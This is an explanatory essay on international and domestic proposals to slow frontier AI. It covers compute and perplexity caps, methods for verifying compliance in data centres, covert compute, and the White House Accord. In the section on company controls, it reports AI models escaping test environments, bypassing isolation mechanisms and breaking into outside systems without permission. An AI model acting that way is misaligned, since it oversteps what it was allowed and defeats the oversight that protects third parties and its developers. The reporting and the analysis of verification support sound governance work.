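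A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pre-training. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, even though almost three years separate them. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost all of that progress. In another example, from Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, although the two had roughly the same pre-training loss. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the successful ones, accounts for much of the difference.

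Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company's software divides the page into 100 tokens and the other's into 50. The first model then has a loss of 1 per token and a perplexity of 2.7, while the second has a loss of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, but the companies also use different test texts. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that, for these reasons, readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. To make a fair comparison, an inspector would need access to each company's unfinished models and a supply of text that no company had trained on.

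Kaplan accepted much of Pachocki's argument, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss excellent for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it: loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that reinforcement learning has alignment problems, and that companies could use the time at a limit to look for better ways to train.

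The objection about reinforcement learning rules out perplexity as the only limit. It is less damaging to the actual proposal, which includes other measurements. Ajeya Cotra of METR has called perplexity a natural metric for many schemes to pace AI. But perplexity has a drawback beyond Kaplan's three, and compute shares it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Companies can measure perplexity to several decimal places without knowing which value is dangerous. It would therefore be more useful as a warning that progress has sped up than as a boundary between safe and unsafe models.

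### What the limits would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing benefits from more advanced AI, giving up the American lead, burdening industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose only future improvements. A temporary limit would postpone most of these, but patients who died during the halt would not benefit from cures that came later.

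As a rough calculation, suppose better AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year and a halt would delay this by ten years. The delay would then lead to 100 million deaths, or 1.25% of a world population of 8 billion. If one counts only people alive today, the halt would save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. If AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the threshold rises to 7.5 points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks a halt would remove nearly all of it should therefore favor the halt in both cases, while someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose it in both. If a covert project builds superintelligence despite the halt, the world still loses the lives that better AI would have saved and gets much less protection from extinction.

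Plan A's supporters expect a smaller sacrifice. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth in the scenario would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people need to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, reject the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. The scenario's growth figures are not evidence that a slowdown would do little economic harm, but they do show that its designers are trying to regulate an economic upheaval and don't expect to prevent one.

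The measures also have different drawbacks. A compute cap is crude because it restricts a large weather-forecasting model as much as a model that can do AI research. A capability threshold spares harmless models but requires expensive tests. Safety cases favour large companies that can afford staff to write them, and a joint laboratory gives up the competition that now lowers prices and gives customers a choice. These differences are a reason to use a compute cap to decide which models need scrutiny, and tests or safety cases to decide which may go ahead. Scher and colleagues' draft does this only between its two thresholds, and it allows no exceptions above the upper one.

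### Restricting research

Limits on research are the most contentious part of the strict drafts. Science depends on people publishing their methods so that others can check and improve them. Outsiders use published methods to test companies' claims, and researchers in poorer countries rely on them to take part in the field. Much safety research also uses the same techniques as capability research.

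Some supporters of a treaty would consider extreme measures. *Article IX*, an annotated part of the campaigners' draft treaty, suggests that states might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to develop superintelligence at humanity's expense. It also cites an estimate by David Luan, who led an Amazon research laboratory, that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. Such a small number doesn't show that a research ban would be practical, because Luan was counting people fit to lead an enormous project, and a student with a few chips might discover a more efficient algorithm. As AI does more of the research, inspectors will also learn less from the number of human experts.

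Scher and colleagues reply that their restrictions are narrow, but they would be hard to draft. A precise list of forbidden topics would miss new ideas and help a covert project see where progress lies, while a vague prohibition would frighten researchers away from harmless work. The United States has kept nuclear-weapon designs secret since 1946, even those that private citizens work out independently, but such designs have few other uses. A method that makes AI training cheaper helps to build translation software and medical models as well as superintelligence.

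Open science would lose less than it first appears, because much frontier research is already unpublished. Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, which is why the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic attracted so much attention. The new limits would most affect universities and companies that still publish their methods.

The case for restricting research also depends on how much compute dangerous training requires. As long as it takes thousands of chips, governments could control the data centres and leave most research alone. If it eventually takes only a few servers, controlling data centres will no longer be enough, and governments will have to either restrict research or accept that somebody will eventually use it to train a dangerous system.

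## How compliance could be checked

A government that stops large training runs at home will want to know that its rivals have stopped theirs. Inspectors would need to check both whether known data centres are doing only what their owners declare and whether anyone is running a large number of undeclared chips. Even perfect monitoring of the known data centres would miss a forbidden training run in a hidden one, and a complete map of the world's chips would not show what they are computing.

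### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes two checks for declared computing and two for undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the code and data its developer named, and then that the model, code and data have the properties the rules require, such as a low score on a test of weapons-related skills. For undeclared computing, they have to account for the full capacity of the known data centres and then rule out hidden ones.

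Baker and his co-authors considered only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which excludes students and small companies. That scale fits a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but the strictest draft, by Scher and colleagues, proposes a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A thousand chips would reach that cap in about a month, so checking it would need methods that can detect smaller runs.

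Chips get most of the attention because inspectors can count them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford) notes that compute is physical and therefore easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what states could verify now or soon, including how much compute there is, where it is, how much of it is used for training, and whether developers ran the safety tests they promised.

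Verification can only show whether developers follow a rule. Baker and colleagues point out that someone has to determine separately whether the rule makes anyone safer.

### One chip from factory to scrapyard

Suppose that an agreement included a register of AI chips. A single chip would pass through five sets of checks.

1. At the packaging plant, inspectors count the finished chips and compare the total with the parts that went in. If each chip needs eight memory stacks and the memory makers delivered eight million, about a million chips should leave the plant, minus the ones that failed testing.
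2. The chip's designer, such as Nvidia, enters its serial number in the register with the buyer's name. Customs officers compare the register with what crosses the border.
3. The data-centre operator reports where the chip went into service, and inspectors visit to read a random sample of serial numbers. If 1% of a site's chips were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal it about 95% of the time, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5%.
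4. While the chip runs, the operator declares its jobs, and inspectors compare the declarations with readings from monitoring equipment.
5. When the chip fails or becomes obsolete, it stays on the register until an inspector has watched somebody destroy it.

Sampling detects large diversions well but small ones poorly. If only 0.1% of the chips were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and a few missing chips might be a clerical error. The parties would have to agree in advance how big a discrepancy justifies a closer look.

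Current tracking falls well short of this. The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), an investigation for the research group C4ADS, found that restricted Nvidia chips still arrive there. The likely routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The investigation also traced who owns an importer that had brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips.

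Smuggling on this scale suggests that any register would be hard to keep accurate, although export controls are not quite a fair comparison because they try to keep chips out of a country whose government wants them. Under a joint agreement, China's own customs service would do part of the count, which would help if the Chinese government meant to comply and hurt if it didn't. Chips bought before the register existed are a harder problem. Inspectors can count new chips at a packaging plant, but for older ones they would have to start from sales records and whatever each government chose to declare.

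Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts of uranium and plutonium for decades, and chips resemble these materials in some ways. Few plants can make them, the process is expensive and slow to copy, and inspectors can measure the quantity. But chips emit no radiation for a detector to find. Plutonium also has few civilian uses, whereas the same chip can recommend films or train a forbidden model, so counting chips doesn't show how their owners use them. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run falls every year as algorithms improve. Finished models, unlike plutonium, can also be copied.

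In one respect, inspectors have an easier job with chips than with plutonium, which remains just as dangerous after decades in a vault. A chip is useless without electricity and cooling, and newer chips outperform it within a few years.

### Inside a declared data centre

The simplest method is to send inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. Inspectors would also need instruments, because a rack of chips doing forbidden work looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The article therefore overstates what inspectors could see when it compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing.

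Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to monitoring data centres with network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Traffic between the chips inside is far heavier, so inspectors would probably have to record random samples of it, at an upfront cost of roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data centre, that means under $1 million for the external links and between $20 million and $150 million for the internal ones.

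Recorded traffic becomes useful when inspectors can re-run the work that produced it:

- The operator makes a digital fingerprint of each job's records and hands it over, so that nobody can alter the records later without changing the fingerprint.
- Inspectors pick jobs at random, after the operator has committed to them.
- A separate set of computers repeats those jobs, using the declared model and the recorded inputs.
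- If the outputs don't match, the operator has some explaining to do.

If an operator falsifies k jobs and inspectors re-run a fraction f of all jobs, the inspectors catch at least one falsified job with probability 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. With one job in a thousand re-run, an operator who falsifies 1,000 jobs gets caught 63% of the time, and one who falsifies 5,000 gets caught more than 99% of the time. A big training run consists of an enormous number of steps, so even light sampling should expose a hidden one.

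Re-running a computation can also help to distinguish training from ordinary use. Anyone with the same model and question can reproduce the model's answer with little computing. A training step depends on weights that have changed since the last step, so reproducing it takes far more data than a question contains. Inspectors could therefore limit the data and computing that any one job may use. Researchers are still working out whether such limits would rule out every kind of training, especially kinds not yet invented.

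Chips also don't always give exactly the same answer twice, because small differences in the order of the arithmetic affect the result. Software can remove this variation, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports that doing so reduces speed by about 5%.

Power meters provide another check. If a site's declared jobs account for only 90% of the electricity its chips have used, the rest might be inefficiency or undeclared work. To tell which, inspectors need good estimates of how much power each kind of job should use, and engineers do not have these yet.

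The same difficulty affects company records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and the chip-hours it used. They think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that further auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of compute a company uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and a 6% error would hardly obscure a change that large. The same error would be far too large for a strict cap on training, because 6% of a site with 100,000 chips is 6,000 chips, which could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about five days.

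### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others into six layers, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Each complete layer should be enough to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected log of what they run | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but the full layer needs development |
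| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | In development, with pilots in 2026 |
| Analog sensors | Sensors such as power meters show how much computing took place, and trusted machines re-run samples | Inspectors need separate, secure computers and tamper-proof equipment | In development |
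| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings | In use, and needs no consent |

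Satellite images and public records would supplement these layers.

Suppose each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 98% (1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup> = 0.984). But a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and a flaw in one supplier's equipment could affect several of the technical layers. If the three human layers always failed together, and so did the three technical ones, the chance of catching a violation would fall to 75% (1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>). Six layers are much better than one, but how much better depends on whether several share the same weakness.

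### What an inspector would learn along the way

Inspections thorough enough to show that a rival is complying can also reveal things it has good reason to hide. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a technical calculation, and inspections were also opportunities to spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

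A rough calculation suggests that the disputed number of inspections mattered less than the quality of the instruments. Suppose the seismometers recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% of the time with seven. If better instruments had reduced the ambiguous tremors to ten, three visits would have found it 30% of the time. Satellites and electricity records could similarly narrow down the buildings that AI inspectors need to visit.

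Daley doubts that better technology would solve the familiar problems of verification, because in AI they make one another worse. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets. If access is limited to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more. Better AI tools would let inspectors detect more in the same records, but also infer more about everything else. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this tension between assurance and exposure to explain why arms control is so rare.

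Checking compliance could expose commercial as well as military secrets. A tap on a frontier developer's network could be used to steal model weights, training methods or customer data. Harack, Trager and their co-authors assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for very sensitive work, and that a future treaty might have to cover even that work. One precaution is to build data centres away from military sites, so that visiting inspectors see only the data centre.

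Their main answer to the problem is a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would examine the building, machines and software before anyone used them. A developer's records would go in, the computers would re-run a sample, and only a verdict on whether the work matched the declaration would come out. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design that does not need chips both sides trust. That design puts the fast machines that repeat the work behind an air gap, with no network connection to the outside, and leaves the security-critical steps to much simpler devices that each side can secure for itself.

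Such designs protect large secrets much better than small ones. If a sealed facility could leak only a thousand bits per second, leaking a model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each would take about 250 years. A new training method might fit on five pages, which could leak in about two minutes.

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually offer a better method. They let the operator prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data or the model. At present they are very slow to produce, and in one small experiment the proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats them as a fallback until they mature.

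The secrecy objection is strongest against rules that require inspectors to understand an algorithm, and weaker against rules about quantities. To check a compute cap, inspectors need to know how much computing took place and roughly what kind, which reveals less than the code does. Daley considers a still more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a threshold and let a joint secretariat monitor it. Each would get a warning of what the other was doing, and neither would have to limit its training. Even this assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become a permanent monopoly, because a side that did would lose by warning its rival.

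### Surveillance of the people who use AI

These protections for companies and governments may not help ordinary users. If people use AI for most of their work and much of their private life, equipment that lets a government check every data centre could also let it read almost everything they write.

Plan A makes this problem unusually acute because it would monitor inference as well as training. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that its optical taps would give governments physical access to AI traffic in readable form. Plan A does contain a privacy measure called zero data retention, under which AI companies do not store what consumers send to their models. But as the essay reports, the plan caps the computing available for it. The caps are in H100 equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip:

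- 100,000 worldwide for consumer services with zero data retention
- 100 million with a probabilistic form of it
- 100 billion with none

If the world used all three allowances in full, about one-millionth of its AI computing would have the strongest protection. The critic adds that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to keep governments in the agreement but nothing comparable to make them follow the privacy rules, so they could stop protecting privacy while still using the taps. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines, so users would have few ways to avoid the monitoring.

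One of the authors replied for the AI Futures Project that most of the other plans it had considered would be worse for surveillance. The author argued that Plan A would make abuse harder because more companies in more countries would have frontier AI and the public could see how developers trained it. The author added that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more computing under zero data retention. But the author accepted that the United States and China might start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, and asked whether critics knew of any plan that would prevent this.

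The offer of looser caps is the most useful part of the reply, because it suggests that the original caps were stricter than the plan required. The comparison with other plans is less convincing. Building a worldwide system of such taps, even for another purpose, makes spying on people much easier, although a government can still spy without one. Baker and colleagues suggest guardrails such as monitoring only large-scale computing, using methods that keep the contents confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. These would help more if they were built into the equipment than if they were only promised.

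The objection also applies less to agreements that limit the number of chips or the size of training runs. If few chips exist outside a small set of sites, inspectors have less reason to monitor how each chip is used. Plan A lets the stock of chips grow enormously and controls how people use it, so it needs more detailed monitoring than a plan that restricts the hardware.

### What works now and what still needs building

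Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, although some would need major investment in new equipment. For other activities, they concluded that technical and political barriers together make agreement unlikely. They also found that governments could improve the prospects by funding research soon.

One assessment compares what states can verify today with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States can already check that countries are pooling resources for a shared goal, because each member of the joint institution can see how the others' contributions are used. They can't yet verify compliance with rules for computing in data centres, but could after the five years. Shared systems for detecting and responding to AI emergencies are also unverifiable today, but might become verifiable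 in that time. For AI in weapons, verification is very limited now and would still be limited then, since few armies would let a rival examine a drone's software.

These judgments rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, the Oxford report assumes that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. These assumptions make its optimistic conclusions about data centres more persuasive. But a five-year effort that began in December 2026 would end in December 2031, two years after the deal in Plan A's scenario and later than any of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for fully automated software engineering. If those forecasts are right, an agreement would have to start before the best methods were ready.

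Verification could start with whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think these personnel-based checks could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that parties could probably circumvent the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, the parties could also use visits and sales records.

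Engineers made some of that progress in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware firm's pilot, which records the work of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips through network taps and then recomputes it. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on racks of H100 servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including the failures, so their findings should be more informative than a developer's account of its own product.

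Progress on other parts is slower. Inspectors might want to erase a rack's memory regularly so that nobody could gradually build a forbidden model in it. In Amodo's initial test, a wipe that the firm could prove took around 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A data centre that lost a day to every wipe would be close to useless, though people working on the problem have suggested much faster versions. Amodo also says that engineers need guidance from governments and companies on which claims to verify first, since a device that confirms a model's identity may not help check how much training took place.

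Rivals can develop some methods of checking compliance together before they agree on any limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. This Joint Verification Experiment helped later arms-control agreements, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which also warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, also looks for lessons in past cooperation. A shared trial on ordinary chips and a harmless model would reveal few secrets, and each government would learn whether it trusted the other's instruments.

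### The chips nobody can account for

Even a good register would miss some chips. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98.5% of them, leaving 300,000 unaccounted for. If each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, together they perform 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> per second and would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in just under ten days.

Many of the untracked chips would be broken, lost in somebody's records or scattered among thousands of owners with nothing to hide, so they would not all be available for a secret cluster. If one organisation could gather a tenth of them, it would need about 96 days to complete the same run.

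Running the cluster unseen would be hard too. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, 300,000 chips would need 420 megawatts, about as much as 350,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which satellites can detect. The project would also need transformers, cooling equipment, and engineers to replace failed parts. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $9 billion. Dividing the hardware among many sites would make each site less conspicuous, but it would require more staff and purchases, so more people could reveal the project.

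Much of this protection disappears under a stricter cap. The thousand chips needed for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP use 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories. Inspectors would have to account for all but a thousand of the 20 million chips, or 99.995%, to rule out such a run by counting alone. No proposed register comes close to that. Strict caps therefore depend much more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, or on greatly reducing the number of privately held chips.

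The stock will also grow. In Plan A's scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million. The AI Futures Project has separately estimated how much compute China could divert if it started a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that China's effort and American enforcement are both competent, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents on the 2029 figure. The median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the project is detected later. At the rate above, 1.5 million H100 equivalents would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under two days.

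Plan A therefore relies on keeping secret projects far behind everyone else, rather than below a fixed number of FLOP. In the scenario branch with a covert project, that project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while roughly 100 million are available for open AI research, 200 times as many. Research needs compute for experiments, so the covert team should fall steadily behind.

That reasoning is weaker for ideas than for hardware. Because Plan A makes AI research public, a covert project could read about every new algorithm as soon as anyone discovered it. The plan therefore lets AI improve mainly through more chips, which a covert project can't copy, and restricts dangerous advances in algorithms. But the extra chips are "dry tinder", a point Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, credits to the researcher Tom Davidson. If the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly switch all of them to the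 research it had held back. Larsen suggests that a version of the plan could limit compute instead. With far fewer chips in the world, however, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would be a much larger share of the total and might give its owner a real advantage.

Larsen describes the covert-project estimate as a best guess. Many members of the team had different intuitions while writing it, and they remain substantially uncertain. They think further work could improve the estimate a good deal and might also find new ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects. The upper end of the interval is fourteen times the lower end, and the estimate assumes a competent American government.

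How long a covert project must run matters as much as how many chips it needs. In the scenario, by 2040 the parties are very confident that no covert project exists. Many years of inspections that find nothing can justify that confidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody starts a covert project, and inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it in any year that it runs. After two years without a discovery, the chance that one exists is still 11%, but after ten years it is below 1%. Inspectors would therefore almost certainly find a project that needs a decade to become dangerous before it got that far, but one that needs only two years would have about an even chance of finishing undetected.

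## How an agreement would bind companies

A treaty binds the states that join it, but companies build most frontier models. If an American company ran a training job that the treaty forbade, the United States, not the company, would have broken the treaty by failing to stop the job. American officials would need a domestic law that let them stop it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member state to forbid people and companies under its jurisdiction to do anything the convention forbids states to do, and to make violations a crime. An AI treaty could include almost the same clause, but several things would still have to go right before the clause affected what happens in a data centre.

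### One duty, from treaty to penalty

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Suppose an American company plans a run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. It would take six stages for the approval requirement to bind the company, and each stage can fail.

1. Treaty text. The US government promises that nobody under its jurisdiction will make such a run without approval. The promise has a hole in it if the text leaves unclear whether "jurisdiction" covers an American company's rented data centre abroad.
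2. National law. Congress makes unapproved runs illegal. It may act late, or pass something weaker than the treaty.
3. Licence. A regulator approves the run for a named data centre and a maximum size. The company could avoid this by splitting the run into 51 pieces, each just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, unless the law adds up all the training that goes into one model.
4. Company control. The company's scheduling software refuses any large job without a licence number. Somebody senior may override it, or an engineer may find a way round it.
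5. Outside audit. An auditor compares the company's job records with the licence. The audit achieves little if the company decides which records to hand over.
6. Penalty. The regulator fines the company, withdraws its licence or asks prosecutors to charge its managers. The company may decide that the breach is worth the price.

The second stage caused trouble for the chemical weapons treaty. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. A similar AI law could keep inspectors out of the data centres that China most wanted them to see. A similar 18-month delay could also leave a compute cap badly out of date before it applied to anyone. If algorithms become six times as efficient each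 year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they would become about 15 times as efficient in that time.

OpenAI's recent history shows that company control can fail through both technical safeguards and executives. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

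If a breach is worth $2 billion to a company and the company has a 30% chance of getting caught, a fine has to exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $6.7 billion, for the company to expect a loss. That is 13% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, while the EU AI Act's maximum fine for large providers of general-purpose models is 3%. Legislators could raise that maximum, but the power to halt a training run, the only penalty on the list that can prevent a disaster, would probably deter companies more because it takes away what they hoped to gain.

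### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the main example of frontier developers coordinating without a treaty. It has something like the fourth and fifth stages (company control and outside audit) but none of the others. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures.

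The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
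| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems. Three of the signatories had good reason to agree to the last requirement. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

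The accord is legally very weak. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that missed every deadline would break no law, though one that falsely told its customers it had passed an audit might break consumer-protection law. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the December meeting, points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. According to Deutscher, the six companies already had several of the practices in place, so some of this would have happened without an accord.

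The accord's reach is also limited. No Chinese company signed it, and neither did some large American ones, including Microsoft and Amazon. Of the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, only Google and Meta signed. A developer outside the accord could therefore rent a great deal of computing power from companies that also didn't sign.

The accord's supporters can point to its speed. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing, whereas the United States took 18 months after ratifying the chemical weapons treaty to pass a statute for it. The administration's task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, has a working group on the accord, and one of its vice chairs is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task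 force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated". But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October, so it is unclear what it would do to a company that ignored the warning. It could still pressure companies informally, since AI companies want government contracts and the goodwill of the people who control chip exports.

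The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. If Congress writes the four commitments into law, the accord will have given companies practice in following them. The danger is that politicians will use the accord as a reason not to pass such a law.

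### The administration's reasons

The administration had rejected international rules well before the accord. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty" among the themes of his speech. In this view, countries should adopt advanced AI and control it themselves, and a global authority would hinder them.

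*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI's development and added, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot." He also said of the companies that "they understand that they have to self-police". Two weeks earlier, Vice President JD Vance had wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). By the day of the signing, Vance was praising the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump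 refused to cooperate with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with its president, Xi Jinping.

The argument is that companies already have a motive to be careful, that limits would endanger America's lead, and that the government can get useful safeguards now without anyone else's permission. The last point is sound even for somebody who wants a treaty, because an American company with working controls and experienced auditors would find it easier to comply with one.

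The point about motive is weaker. Several of the executives who are supposed to police themselves had just asked for help. Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for giving safety measures time to catch up. But Huang and Zuckerberg have played down the danger of runaway AI. All five companies could accept the accord because it requires none of them to go slower than it wants to. Audits might give developers some of the assurance they need about their rivals, but self-policing will not stop a developer that would race even against a careful rival.

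### When rivals agree to slow down

The companies cannot simply agree among themselves to go slower. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between rivals to limit output much like a deal to raise prices. A good motive is unlikely to excuse such a deal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. European law explicitly forbids agreements that limit or control "technical development", though it allows some exceptions. A waiver from American antitrust law would not protect a company in Europe.

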